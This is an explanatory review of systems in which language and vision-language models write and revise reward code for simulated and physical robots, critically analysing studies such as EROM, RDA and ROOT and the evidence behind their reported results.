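The volunteer ranked the four worst policies correctly but swapped the top two, policies 2 and 5. These two ran in slightly different directions, so the time each took to leave the picture was a poor guide to its speed. Because of the swap, the next round built on a policy that scored 24% below the best available.

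In the fourth round the volunteer erred again, choosing a policy that scored 6.363 over one that scored 6.813. This error probably mattered less because the two reward functions differ only in their constants, so GPT-4o would have started the fifth round from much the same code either way. Over five rounds, the chosen policies scored 4.521, 6.069, 6.814, 6.363 and 6.983.

These choices seem to have been good enough to guide the search, but they did not correct errors in the reward code. In all five chosen rewards, the penalty for using too much force has the form −w·exp(−x/T), where x is the total force at the joints and w and T are constants. This term equals −w when there is no force and approaches zero as the force increases, so it penalizes the robot for using little force instead of too much. The penalties for unnatural poses and large actions contain the same error.

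The sign error had little effect on behaviour because w never exceeded 0.02. But in the second round GPT-4o lowered T from 1.0 to 0.1 and wrote that this would make the penalties more significant, when it actually pushes them closer to zero. It kept adjusting T in later rounds without fixing the sign. Human choices between videos don't tell the language model about this kind of mistake, which someone reading the code could find quickly.

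The two hand tasks were difficult to judge for a different reason. The volunteers could not estimate the exact angle between the object and its target orientation, although the video displayed the target nearby. They could still judge the hand by how often the target changed, since a new target appears each time the hand reaches the old one. The frequency of these changes is a useful sign because it is close to the true score, which counts consecutive successes.

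The Anymal task had no such sign, and Yu and colleagues left it out of the trial. In this task a four-legged robot has to follow randomly chosen velocities, forwards, sideways and in rotation. Viewers see the robot move but can't tell from the video what it was supposed to do. Here the usual difficulty is reversed, since F takes one line of code and a person is the one who can't judge. An arrow in the video showing the commanded direction and speed might have made the task judgeable, much as the displayed target did for the hands. (The researchers left out three other tasks because GPT-4 solved them without any feedback.)

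### A jump like a person's

All five tasks in the trial have a formula for success, so human feedback could at best match the formula. Yu and colleagues therefore added a task without one, which was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human". Without human feedback, the most common result was what they call a leg-lift jump. The humanoid raises one leg, pushes off with the other, and then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. This would count as a success under a fitness score based on height off the ground.

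In the first round, the volunteer rejected a humanoid that left the ground with a leg-lift jump and chose one that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never took off. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping.

In the first choice, the volunteer picked the attempt that looked more likely to lead to a human-like jump, even though it was the worse jump. A score of current performance cannot capture that potential. Yu and colleagues report that leg-lift jumps improved little in later rounds, which supports the volunteer's judgment. The wording of the question could matter here, because a rater asked which of two videos shows the better jump might well choose the one in which the agent leaves the ground.

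The reward code does not describe what the volunteer was looking for. The first five versions have the same four terms, for upward movement, horizontal drift, contact force and the leg joints, and GPT-4o mainly adjusts their constants. In the fifth version, the leg-joint term is exp(−q/0.02), where q is the average distance of the leg joints from their zero positions in radians. The term equals 1 when the joints are at zero and less than 0.01 once q reaches 0.1, so it discourages the bending that the volunteer liked. Training still produced the two-legged jump, presumably because of the term for upward movement. Another training run on this code could produce a different jump, just as a single reward produced both the trotting and the dragging robots.

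Twenty other volunteers compared the final jump with the best one produced without feedback, and 17 preferred the volunteer-guided jump. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The two papers differ on how the losing video was chosen. According to the original paper, a volunteer picked it after five experiments with 36 candidates each. Yu and colleagues write in the follow-up that GPT-4o picked it from 30 candidates. If a volunteer picked it, the vote is evidence that feedback between rounds improved the jump. If GPT-4o did, part of the difference could come from a person having chosen one video and a model the other.

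## Critiques written by vision-language models

In the studies described so far, a person had to watch recordings in every round, but a VLM can do this instead. After each round of training, the VLM receives a recording of the rollout and writes a critique, which replaces the human comment in the next prompt. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* that their VLM answers in under ten seconds, so a loop with many rounds can run without anyone watching.

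### What the model sees and what it returns

A VLM usually receives a video as a series of still frames, so the designer has to decide which frames to include. Narin (2024), in *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models*, built EROM, which adds video to Eureka's loop. GPT-4V could take only a limited number of images, so Narin sampled 200 frames from a one-minute recording, one every 0.3 seconds. That is enough to show a robot falling over or standing still, but not the timing of its steps. In a trot with two strides per second, a pair of feet lands every quarter of a second, so many landings would fall between frames. *The Escalator Problem* (2025), a paper about AI for accessibility, points out that no later processing can recover motion lost in sampling.

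Frames can also be chosen by content. *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to revise a humanoid's control program rather than reward code, but the critique works the same way. GPT-5.4 writes a short analysis program that scans the rollout's logged numbers and returns a summary of up to 200 words, along with the moments when something relevant happened, such as a hand touching a box. The model then sees ten frames, taken from those moments, with evenly spaced frames filling any remaining places.

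A recording alone gives a critic little basis for advice about code, so most systems add other information. Yao and colleagues give their VLM the reward code and the component statistics along with the video. Numerical data can also help a VLM interpret the images. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (2025) reports that a VLM described a robot's motions more accurately when it was also given joint angles and the state of the robot's hand, although it still struggled with fine changes over time. But when a critic has the video, the code and the statistics, a correct diagnosis could have come from any of them.

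In VIRAL (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic et al., 2025), a small open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only describes what the agent does. A second model combines this description with training statistics and advises a third, which writes the reward code.

*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MoVLR, a system that controls a simulated human body with 700 muscles. Gemini 2.0 Flash has to answer yes or no to whether the body completed the task, list the main problems, and suggest reward terms with weights. It is prompted to leave fine details until the basic task works, and to give directions from the body's point of view, since left and right swap when the body faces the camera. In a separate prompt, Gemini picks the better of the new video and the best one so far.

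The VLM can also fill in a configuration instead of writing free text. In *Reflection-Based Task Adaptation for Self-Improving VLA* (2025), it watches videos of failures and then configures the reward from a library of ready-made components. This avoids errors in writing formulas, but the VLM can only correct problems that the library covers. In *RDA* (2026), the system that Lee and colleagues compared with Eureka, the VLM diagnoses each subtask separately. *Video2Reward* (2024), by Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, sends the language model numbers that measure how closely each joint's path matches a reference video, instead of a written critique.

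### One model watches and another edits the code

Mahesheka, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos*, divide the work between two models. Their robots learn to imitate short clips of animals and people, such as a jumping spider. If L measures how much the robot's behaviour ξ differs from the clip, and R is the reward, the chain rule gives the direction in which to change R:

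∇L = (∂L/∂ξ) · (∂ξ/∂R)

The first factor describes how a change in behaviour would affect the match with the clip, and the second describes how a change in the reward would affect the behaviour. Nobody can compute these derivatives from ordinary internet videos, so Mahesheka and colleagues replace each factor with a model whose output, in text or code, serves the same purpose.

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a VLM, watches the reference clip, which lasts 10 to 15 seconds. It writes a short description of the task and lists the three most important things for the reward to include.
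2. GPT-4o, which never sees a video, turns this into reward code. Its prompt includes the environment code, so it knows which variables exist.
3. The system trains a policy on the reward and records a rollout.
4. Gemini compares the rollout with the clip. It also receives the environment code, the reward code and the component statistics. It answers under four headings: problems, a component to rewrite, a component to remove and a component to add.
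5. GPT-4o receives this critique and the component statistics, and writes a new version of the reward. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to GPT-4o.

Steps 3 to 5 then repeat, with a limit of five rounds. Each round has only one candidate, so there is no selection.

One printed run starts with an "ant" that should jump forward like a spider. The first reward was

r = 0.1·v + 0.1·v·[w > 1.0] + u − s

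where v is forward speed, w is upward speed, u is 1 when the body is upright, and s is the overall speed of the joints. The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The code sets any negative total to zero. The table shows Gemini's critique of the resulting policy and what GPT-4o did with it.

| Heading | Gemini's critique | GPT-4o's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The ant does not jump and seems "stuck in a vibrating state" | |
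| Rewrite | The upward speed required for the jump reward may be too high | Lowers it from 1.0 to 0.5 and makes the jump reward ten times larger |
| Remove | The penalty for rough landings may block the joint movements that a jump needs | Deletes the penalty |
| Add | Reward the ant for rising above a certain height | Pays 1 whenever the body is higher than 0.5 |

The new reward was

r = 0.1·v + v·[w > 0.5] + [h > 0.5] + u

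where h is the height of the body.

The diagnosis was right. An upright ant that stands still gets 1 under the first reward. If it jumps forward at 1 m/s, the other terms add only 0.2, while turning its eight joints at just 0.5 radians per second subtracts about 1.4. The total is then negative, so the ant gets nothing and would do better by standing still.

The error arose when GPT-4o turned Gemini's first description into code. Gemini had suggested penalizing hard or unstable landings, but GPT-4o wrote a penalty on joint speed that applies at all times, including during take-off. Gemini found the problem one round later. It may not have needed the video to do so, because the formula alone shows that the penalty outweighs everything else.

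After the revision the ant threw itself upwards and flipped over. Gemini asked for a penalty on rotation and for a jump reward that put more weight on forward motion. It also called the height reward redundant, because the jump reward already encouraged the ant to leave the ground. GPT-4o followed all of this advice and wrote

r = 1.1·v + 0.5·w + u − 0.1·(speed of rotation)

Each suggestion was reasonable, but together they removed the reward for jumping. The ant received the old jump reward only while it was rising fast. The new reward adds 0.5·w, which is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it sums to about zero over a whole jump. An ant that runs along the ground at the same speed gets just as much reward. The printed log ends with this version. Mahesheka and colleagues report that their ant did learn to crouch and jump, so either a later revision repaired the reward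 or jumping turned out to be a fast way to move.

### What the text leaves out

GPT-4o's only information about the rollout is Gemini's critique and the component statistics. The prompt for Gemini points this out and asks for specific suggestions about the motion, but the critiques still contain few quantities. In a second printed run, a humanoid had to run like the man in the clip. Gemini wrote that the torso was too upright and suggested rewarding a pitch angle "within a natural range for running". It did not give an angle in degrees, although the clip showed the runner's lean.

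GPT-4o therefore had to guess the range, and it also used the wrong variable. Its code uses the torso's rotation rate as if it were the angle. A humanoid that holds a steady forward lean has a rotation rate of zero and earns nothing, while one that is tipping forwards earns up to 0.2 per step. The reward function could have computed the angle from the torso's orientation, which it receives as an input.

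The term for arm movement contains a similar error. Gemini asked for a penalty on the angular velocity of the arms, but GPT-4o used the angular velocity of the torso instead. The previous version was computed from how upright the torso was, so it did not measure the arms either. Gemini had that code in its prompt when it wrote its critique, but it still blamed the term for the robot's outstretched arms, as though the formula matched the name. Showing the critic the code is therefore not a reliable check on the translation.

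GPT-4o also changed weights that the critique had not mentioned. It cut the weight on forward speed from 10 to 2 and replaced a mild penalty on the size of the actions with a severe one. If all 21 actions have a size of 0.3, the old penalty is 0.63 and the new one is 18.9. A humanoid running at 5 m/s with such actions would earn 10 for speed and lose 18.9 to the penalty, so it would score higher by standing still. The component statistics are meant to help with choices like this, but they describe the policy trained on the old weights.

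Giving both jobs to one model would avoid this handoff, as in EROM, where GPT-4V looks at the frames and writes the code. But Mahesheka and colleagues got better results from two models than from a single VLM on both tasks where they compared them, with five runs each. Soedarmadji and colleagues, who paired Gemini with the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, found that a single model often produced invalid or incomplete code and failed to improve the behaviour over successive rounds.

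These results depend on how well the VLMs of 2024 and 2025 could write code, and newer VLMs are better at it. Choi and colleagues use GPT-5.4 for everything, but in separate steps, and the prompt for editing the code includes GPT-5.4's written feedback but not the frames. A single model can therefore lose the same information if the designer passes only text from one step to the next. The designer could reduce the loss by requiring the critique to give measurements, such as a lean of 10 degrees, and to name the variable that should measure each quantity.

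### Whether the pictures help

All the studies in the table below report better results from their full systems. Fewer show that images of the rollout caused the improvement, because several comparisons also changed something else. *AgenticRL* (Khan, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives GPT-5.5 a picture of the place where a drone has to fly, but diagnoses the drone's flights from numbers.

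| Study | Tasks and models | Trials | Reported effect | What changed besides images of the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues | Lunar lander; Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10 runs per condition, 100 tests each | Success rate 18.33% better | One extra revision, using training statistics |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 household tasks; Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o | 40 per task | Success from 42.25% to 74.5% | Extra revisions and a new way of planning the reward |
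| Mahesheka and colleagues | 5 imitated motions; Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o | 5 runs | Better than Eureka on all 5 | A reference clip; fewer candidates and no selection |
| Khan and colleagues | 5 drone tasks; GPT-5.5 | 100 per task | Average success from 74.2% to 96.4% | Only a picture of the scene changed |
| Soedarmadji and colleagues | Walking and handling objects; Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No count of runs given | Longer walks and smaller errors than with text summaries | Probably the selection of candidates |
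| Narin | Running ant and humanoid; GPT-4V | 32 rewards per condition, best one retrained 5 times | Ant from 3.38 to 6.13, humanoid from 4.81 to 5.42 | Nothing |
| Choi and colleagues | 4 humanoid tasks; GPT-5.4 | 5 runs per task | Average success from 30.3% to 52.6% | Nothing, but the system revises control code |

The 18.33% figure for VIRAL compares a first reward with the version after one round of feedback, on a task where the lander had to touch down safely between two poles. The second version benefited from a video description, but also from training statistics and a second attempt. A better control would be the first reward revised once using only the statistics. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues don't say whether 18.33% means percentage points or a relative improvement.

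Yao and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale. They started from the rewards supplied by RoboGen, an earlier system. Besides adding video feedback, they had GPT-4o lay out each task as a graph of stages before writing the reward, and they revised the result up to eight times. They tested the system without the graph but not without the VLM. Performance on a drawer-opening task fell late in training, and they suspect that the VLM misread the videos.

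In the comparison with Eureka, Mahesheka and colleagues gave Gemini the reference clip, while Eureka had only text and a fitness score. Their method won even though it trained one candidate per round and Eureka had a budget of 40 per run. It also beat a version of Eureka that selected candidates by the expert-tuned score used in the final evaluation. The additional information clearly helped, but much of the benefit may have come from showing Gemini how a spider jumps rather than what the robot did wrong.

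In another comparison, more informative about the critiques themselves, they replaced Gemini with a person and had GPT-4o edit the code as before. The two versions scored similarly, and ten participants gave them similar ratings for how closely the robots matched the clips. Gemini's critiques were therefore about as useful as a person's on these five motions, although five runs per method may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

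In the drone study, Khan and colleagues record collisions, landing errors and similar measures in what they call a diagnosis packet. GPT-5.5 uses the packet to write an account of what failed and how the reward should change. Without this step, the average success rate over the five tasks was 57%, compared with 96.4% for the full system. This suggests that a written diagnosis helps even when the critic is given no images or video of the flight.

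Removing the picture of the scene lowered the average to 74.2%. The loss was largest for crossing a barrier and landing, where success fell from 93% to 48%, and smallest for flying through a gate, where it fell from 100% to 95%. A picture of the layout plausibly matters more when the drone has to find a way over a wall. But success also fell from 98% to 76% for flying in a circle, a task with no obstacles, so some of these differences may be chance. The 100 trials per task measure how reliable one trained policy is, and say little about how much the results would vary if GPT-5.5 wrote the rewards again. (Khan and colleagues also report a 71% improvement over the initial rewards. Their averages give 143% if the initial reward is the one written without examples, and 27% if it is the one written with examples.)

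Soedarmadji and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of video. They adapted Eureka to their muscle model by giving the language model text summaries of the rollouts, and matched the number of rounds and samples. They also tested Gemini with four evenly spaced frames instead of the full video. The full video gave better results than either alternative in both walking and handling objects. In a ten-second recording, four frames would be about three seconds apart, so they could show posture but not the rhythm of a gait.

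Gemini used the video both to choose the best version and to write the critique, and a system without video can't choose in that way. The advantage over text summaries could therefore come from better selection, better diagnosis or both. The paper is inconsistent about how MoVLR compares with expert-written rewards. Its results section puts MoVLR slightly below them in walking, but its conclusion says MoVLR outperformed them. On rough ground, the body covered 2.76 metres in ten seconds, although the instruction was to walk at about 1 m/s.

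EROM directly tests whether video helps GPT-4V write reward code. Narin gave the model the same earlier reward functions and statistics in both conditions, and added video in only one. The best reward written with video scored 81% higher on the ant and 13% higher on the humanoid. The score is based on distance covered, so the test shows whether video helps a robot run faster, but not whether it helps with goals that have no numerical measure.

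Another of Narin's experiments suggests that chance could explain much of this. Before any feedback, Narin added a still image of the idle robot to the first prompt and again took the best of 32 rewards. The ant's score rose from 1.76 to 6.38, while the humanoid's fell from 5.33 to 3.17. It is hard to see why a picture of a motionless robot would help one and harm the other. Both changes are larger than those from adding video, so the best of 32 rewards probably varies a lot from one search to the next. Retraining the winning reward five times doesn't measure that variation. Narin calls the results tentative and the study a proof of concept.

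Choi and colleagues repeated the whole revision process five times for each task and condition. They began with control programs that almost always failed and varied only what GPT-5.4 saw of the rollouts.

| Information about the rollout | Average success after revision |
|---|---|
| Numbers only | 30.3% |
| Numbers and evenly spaced frames | 30.6% |
| Numbers and frames of key moments | 32.0% |
| Numbers and both kinds of frame | 52.6% |

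Adding pictures made almost no difference unless they included both evenly spaced frames and frames of key moments. Choi and colleagues explain that evenly spaced frames can miss a brief contact, while frames of key moments can leave out how the robot got there. On the box-pushing task, evenly spaced frames reached 1.8% and key moments 5.4%, both worse than the 19.6% for numbers alone. Combining the two kinds of frames reached 42.4%. With five runs per task, the standard deviations are often as large as the averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

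## Subtask scores and a memory of past attempts

When a robot fails at one stage of a long task, a critique of the whole video may not make clear which stage it was. And if each prompt contains only the latest reward and its critique, the language model may suggest a change that already failed in an earlier round. Two systems from 2026 address these problems. RDA, by Lee and colleagues, has a VLM score each stage of the task separately. *ROOT* presents a system of the same name that stores every attempt and has language models choose which one to revise.

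### How RDA scores a rollout

RDA uses GPT-5 for every step except training. GPT-5 first reads the instruction and the environment code, looks at an image of the scene, and divides the task into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one. For plugging a charger into a socket, it listed these:

1. Move the gripper above the charger.
2. Grasp the charger.
3. Lift it off the table.
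4. Carry it to the socket and align the plug.
5. Insert it.

GPT-5 then writes several reward functions guided by the subtasks. Each component ranges from 0 to 1 before weighting, and completing the task earns a large bonus. RDA trains a policy on each function and records three rollouts per policy.

GPT-5 judges a rollout from 20 images, the reward code and the logged value of each component. For each subtask, it describes what the robot did, gives a score and explains the score. The method allows any score from 0 to 1, but the prompt lists only three: 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0 for failure. Lee and colleagues also instruct GPT-5 to look for unintended strategies, such as crawling to a place instead of walking there.

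RDA averages the scores over all subtasks and rollouts to rate a candidate:

s̄ = (1/KJ) · Σ s(k, j)

Here K is the number of rollouts, J is the number of subtasks, and s(k, j) is the score for subtask j in rollout k. The candidate with the highest average becomes the basis for the next round.

In one charger rollout, the robot carried the charger to the socket but hovered there without inserting it. GPT-5 scored the five subtasks 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.7. A policy that inserted the charger after a clumsy grasp, lift and approach might score 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which also averages 0.7. Because every subtask counts equally, RDA can select a policy that does the early subtasks well over one that completes the task.

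After selection, GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and it then revises the reward. It will judge the next rollouts against the new list. In the charger example, it concluded that the rewards for closeness and alignment had levelled off, so the robot gained little by pushing. It rewrote the fourth subtask to require gentle contact with the socket, and the revised code contains a new term based on exp(−d/0.01), where d is the distance to the goal in metres. The exponential equals 0.14 at two centimetres and 0.61 at half a centimetre, so the robot gains most of this reward at the end of the movement.

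The revision notes printed with this code describe a different change, from exp(−200d) to exp(−20d). That change would raise the reward at one centimetre from the goal from 0.14 to 0.82, giving the robot more incentive to hover. According to the notes, the robot's fault was staying far from the socket, but the critique describes a robot that reached it. The notes and the code probably come from different candidates.

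### From a torso push to a gate on both hands

Lee and colleagues' main example is the task in which a humanoid has to push a package to a target, where Eureka's policy threw the package. The full instruction includes placing both hands behind the package. GPT-5 divided the task into seven subtasks and judged an early rollout as follows.

| Subtask | Score | What GPT-5 reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stand upright | 0.5 | Soon drops into a crouch |
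| Walk to the box and get behind it | 1 | Reaches the correct side |
| Place both hands firmly on the rear face | 0.5 | Leans on the box; hand contact is weak and uneven |
| Align body and box with the destination | 1 | Box moves straight towards the target |
| Push while keeping balance | 0.5 | Pushes steadily, but in a crouch |
| Control the force of the push | 0.5 | Slows down near the target |
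| Stop within 0.1 m of the target | 0.5 | Stops close by, but never registers a success |

The average is 0.64. GPT-5 supported its score for the hands with logged values of the hand-contact component, which was 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40. It concluded that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for using the hands, and reworded the third subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout the push.

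The new reward code first computes a contact score h for each hand:

h = exp(−5d) · b

In this formula, d is the hand's distance in metres from the centre of the box's rear face, and b is close to 1 when the hand is behind the box. The code then uses the lower of the two scores as a gate on the reward for pushing:

forward reward = (1 − exp(−v)) · min(h_left, h_right)

where v is the speed of the box towards the target. The same gate applies to the reward for having the box near the target.

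Taking the minimum makes the reward depend on both hands. Suppose the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0.1. An average would give 0.45, so a robot could earn a good part of the reward with one hand. The minimum is 0.1, so at 0.4 m/s the gate reduces the forward reward from 0.33 to 0.03. If both hands scored 0.8, the robot would earn 0.26 at that speed.

The formula still measures how close the hands are to the centre of the box instead of whether they touch it. If a robot places its palms flat on the box 40 centimetres apart, each hand is 20 centimetres from the centre and scores only about 0.36. A robot that keeps its hands near the centre while pushing with its torso scores higher. Someone would have to spot this in a later video, as with the trotting robot that bounced on all four feet.

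As with the trot, a gate can leave an untrained robot with little to learn from, but RDA can start training from the best policy of the previous round, which can already walk to the box. However, the final reward code may not produce the same behaviour when a policy is trained from scratch, since the final policy learned some of its skill from earlier rewards.

Lee and colleagues present the example as a single revision cycle, but the first reward they print cannot have produced the rollout described in the critique. Its hand-contact component never exceeds 0.15, while the values in the critique reach 0.53. The example therefore shows how a critique led to an edit, but not the exact code before the edit.

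Over five rounds, the alignment rating on this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The success rate reached 1.0 within the first two rounds, while the robot was still leaning on the box, so a loop guided only by the success rate would have had nothing left to improve.

### RDA's results on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench, with three runs per task. They compared it with Eureka, which had the same model, instructions and training budget. They measured success with the benchmark's own check. For alignment, GPT-4.1 rated each video from 1 to 5 on how well the robot followed the instruction. The researchers used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 to reduce bias, although both are OpenAI models and may favour the same behaviour.

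They collected 60 ratings per task and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. (They describe the rescaling as division by five, but that could not produce the scores below 0.2 that they report.)

| | RDA | Eureka | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| ManiSkill, success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| HumanoidBench, alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 or 0.25 |
| HumanoidBench, success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 or 0.08 |

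The last column has two values for HumanoidBench because the paper's bar chart shows 0.16 and 0.05, while its text gives 0.25 and 0.08. The results for the individual tasks average to the figures in the chart. By either set of figures, the human-written rewards did much worse than both automatic methods.

On ManiSkill, RDA's lead in alignment comes from two tasks, inserting the charger and standing a peg upright. On the other ten tasks, Eureka's alignment averages 0.96 and RDA's 0.94. RDA was the only method to insert the charger, with a success rate of 0.67. But Eureka did better than RDA at inserting a peg sideways into a hole, on both alignment (0.88 against 0.50) and success (0.99 against 0.67).

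The four HumanoidBench tasks also differ widely.

| Task | RDA alignment | Eureka alignment | RDA success | Eureka success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and leave | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball layup | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Package delivery fits Lee and colleagues' account best, since both methods nearly always succeeded and RDA followed the instruction much more closely. The project page, *RDA*, goes further and calls RDA the only method to solve this task. That claim holds only if throwing the package doesn't count, because Eureka passed the benchmark's check 95% of the time.

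The basketball result casts doubt on the alignment ratings. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's policies full marks although they never scored a basket. Its instructions allow full marks only for videos in which the robot achieves every goal, so these ratings were wrong by that standard. Excluding this task reduces RDA's lead over Eureka in average alignment on HumanoidBench from 0.23 to 0.14, with RDA at 0.60 and Eureka at 0.46.

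Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of baskets to the subtasks, because the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from letting go of it, so it rarely explored throwing. Splitting a task into stages makes failures easier to locate, but it can also lead the robot to stop at an early stage. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy the current subtask as input, so that it can stop pursuing the catch once the robot has the ball.

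### Which parts of RDA help

Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, and averaged the results over charger insertion and package delivery.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also starts from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also has a VLM analyse the rollouts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

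Analysing the rollouts made by far the biggest difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that visual feedback is the critical mechanism, but this step also gave GPT-5 the components' logged values, and it cited them in some of its most specific observations, such as the weak hand contact. A critic with the same logs and no images might have found some of the same faults. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, images added little to the numbers except in one combination of frames.

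The subtasks raised alignment by only 0.02. Lee and colleagues credit them with raising the success rate from 0.83 to 1.00, but their separate results for the two tasks cast doubt on that increase. Full RDA's success rate was 0.67 with the charger and 1.00 with the package, which averages 0.83, the same as without subtasks. The two tasks are also among the four on which RDA's lead over Eureka in alignment was largest, so the gain from analysing rollouts is probably smaller on other tasks.

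Generating eight candidates per round instead of one also raised alignment from 0.46 to 0.84 and success from 0.20 to 1.00. The single-candidate version still beat Eureka on alignment, although it succeeded less often. The gain from more candidates comes partly from better selection and partly from more chances to write good code.

### Keeping every attempt

RDA builds each round on the previous round's winning candidate. GPT-5 receives that candidate's code and critique when it revises the reward, but no record of the losing candidates or of earlier rounds.

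ROOT (Reward Optimization via Observable Trees) keeps every attempt in a tree. Each node holds one attempt: its reward code, the trained policy, simulator measurements and Gemini 3.1 Pro's description of the rollout. A revision becomes a child of the attempt it revises. Code that crashes stays in the tree with its error message. A separate document collects general lessons from the experiments.

The trotting robot example shows why old attempts can be useful. Suppose the tree contains three attempts, and let c again be the share of steps on which diagonally opposite feet land together.

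| Attempt | Revision of | Change to the reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (first version) | Rewards speed, penalizes wrong height | Drags its hind legs |
| 2 | 1 | Adds 0.5·c | Bounces on all four feet |
| 3 | 1 | Multiplies speed by c | Stands still |

A model given only attempt 3 and the complaint that the robot doesn't move might remove the multiplication, which would bring back the dragging. If it is given the whole tree, the model can return to attempt 2, where the diagonal feet at least land together, and reward the robot for having only one diagonal pair on the ground at a time.

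Other systems keep a history in different ways. *MLREF* (2026) stores reward modules in a pool, combines them into new rewards and rolls back changes that fail. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, use a tree like ROOT's but choose the next node with a formula:

priority = Q + λ · (√(2·log(N_parent + 1)/N_child) + v)

Q reflects the fitness scores of a reward and its descendants, rescaled from 0 to 1. N_parent and N_child count how often the search has visited the parent and the node itself, so a rarely visited node gets a higher priority. v is based on the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on, which shifts effort from exploring new branches to improving the best ones.

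On seven tasks with GPT-4o and 80 reward functions per method, RF-Agent averaged 2.68, compared with 2.00 for Eureka and 2.03 for an automatic version of REvolve. A score of 1 means performance equal to that of the human-written reward. This is good evidence that a longer memory helps even without video. However, Q requires a fitness score, and ROOT is meant for goals such as "creep forward like a spider", which have no ready-made score.

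### How ROOT chooses the next experiment

ROOT leaves the choice to a debate between three roles, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. The **Proposer** reads the tree, opens the records it needs and suggests which attempt to revise, what to change and what should happen as a result.
2. The **Critic** checks this plan against the records. It has to name at least one attempt that the Proposer overlooked and at least one flaw in the plan.
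3. The **Strategist** answers the objections and writes the final instructions, including the formulas, the range for each weight and the simulator variables to use.

ROOT's Critic reviews the plan, while Gemini watches the rollout. The Critic must raise an objection every time, which makes it harder for it to just agree but also forces it to find fault with a sound plan. Under the Proposer's rules, if an attempt has at least two revisions and none improved on it, the Proposer should treat that branch as stuck and go elsewhere. If a robot moves its legs rhythmically without getting anywhere, the Proposer should treat this as a partial success worth building on.

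Claude then writes the code from the Strategist's instructions alone, without seeing the debate. The instructions specify both the range and the variable, which should reduce the guessing that went wrong in Mahesheka and colleagues' system. The instructions can still be wrong, but a person can read them before training starts.

ROOT also limits the damage from bad video descriptions. If Gemini's description conflicts with the simulator's measurements of survival or movement, the Proposer has to rely on the measurements. A policy whose episodes end after a few steps has failed, whatever Gemini wrote. This only works for faults that the simulator measures, and much of what makes a movement look like a spider's isn't measured.

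Unlike RDA, ROOT trains every candidate from scratch. A good policy's skill therefore can't come from training on an earlier reward, although it may still come partly from a lucky training run.

### ROOT's results

ROOT's developers tested it on seven simulated tasks. Two were to hop or run as fast as possible. In two others, an ant had to creep like a spider or crawl sideways like a crab, and in the remaining three, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had to pace, trot or canter. The developers compared ROOT with five earlier methods, including Eureka and Text2Reward, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rewards for every method. Each method generated as many candidates as its own procedure specified.

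ROOT came first or second on measured performance in all seven tasks. Three VLMs not used in the search also rated the videos from 1 to 5 for posture and limb coordination. They gave ROOT the highest or joint-highest rating on six tasks. Its average rating was 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the next-best method.

ROOT's prompts for the trot and the pace required the reward to include a component for the timing of foot contacts. This makes the two tasks weaker tests of video feedback than they seem, because ROOT's good trot doesn't show that its VLM would have noticed if the component had been missing.

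For the two ant tasks and the canter, people compared ROOT's videos with those of the other methods, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task, so their preference was slight on at least one task. If ROOT won 31 of 100 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 40, for example, the reported preference would be 52%. The percentages also pool all the other methods, so where the result is near 50%, one of them could still be better than ROOT on that task.

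The trotting policy then ran on a physical Go2 without further training. Over seven or eight trials per controller, it was compared with Unitree's own controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward. ROOT's policy had the most regular stepping rhythm and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs. Unitree's controller came closer to landing diagonal feet at the same moment, as a trot requires. In this test, the gait transferred from simulation to hardware, though the policy's reward had to include foot timing.

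### History and video

Two reduced versions of ROOT test what the tree and the video contribute. One lacks the history, and the other lacks both the history and the video feedback.

| Version | Crab crawl | Spider creep | Canter | Average accuracy | Average VLM rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ROOT | 47.7% | 35.5% | 70.5% | 51.2% | 3.98 |
| Without history | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.6% | 10.7% | 2.80 |
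| Without history or video | 1.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.84 |

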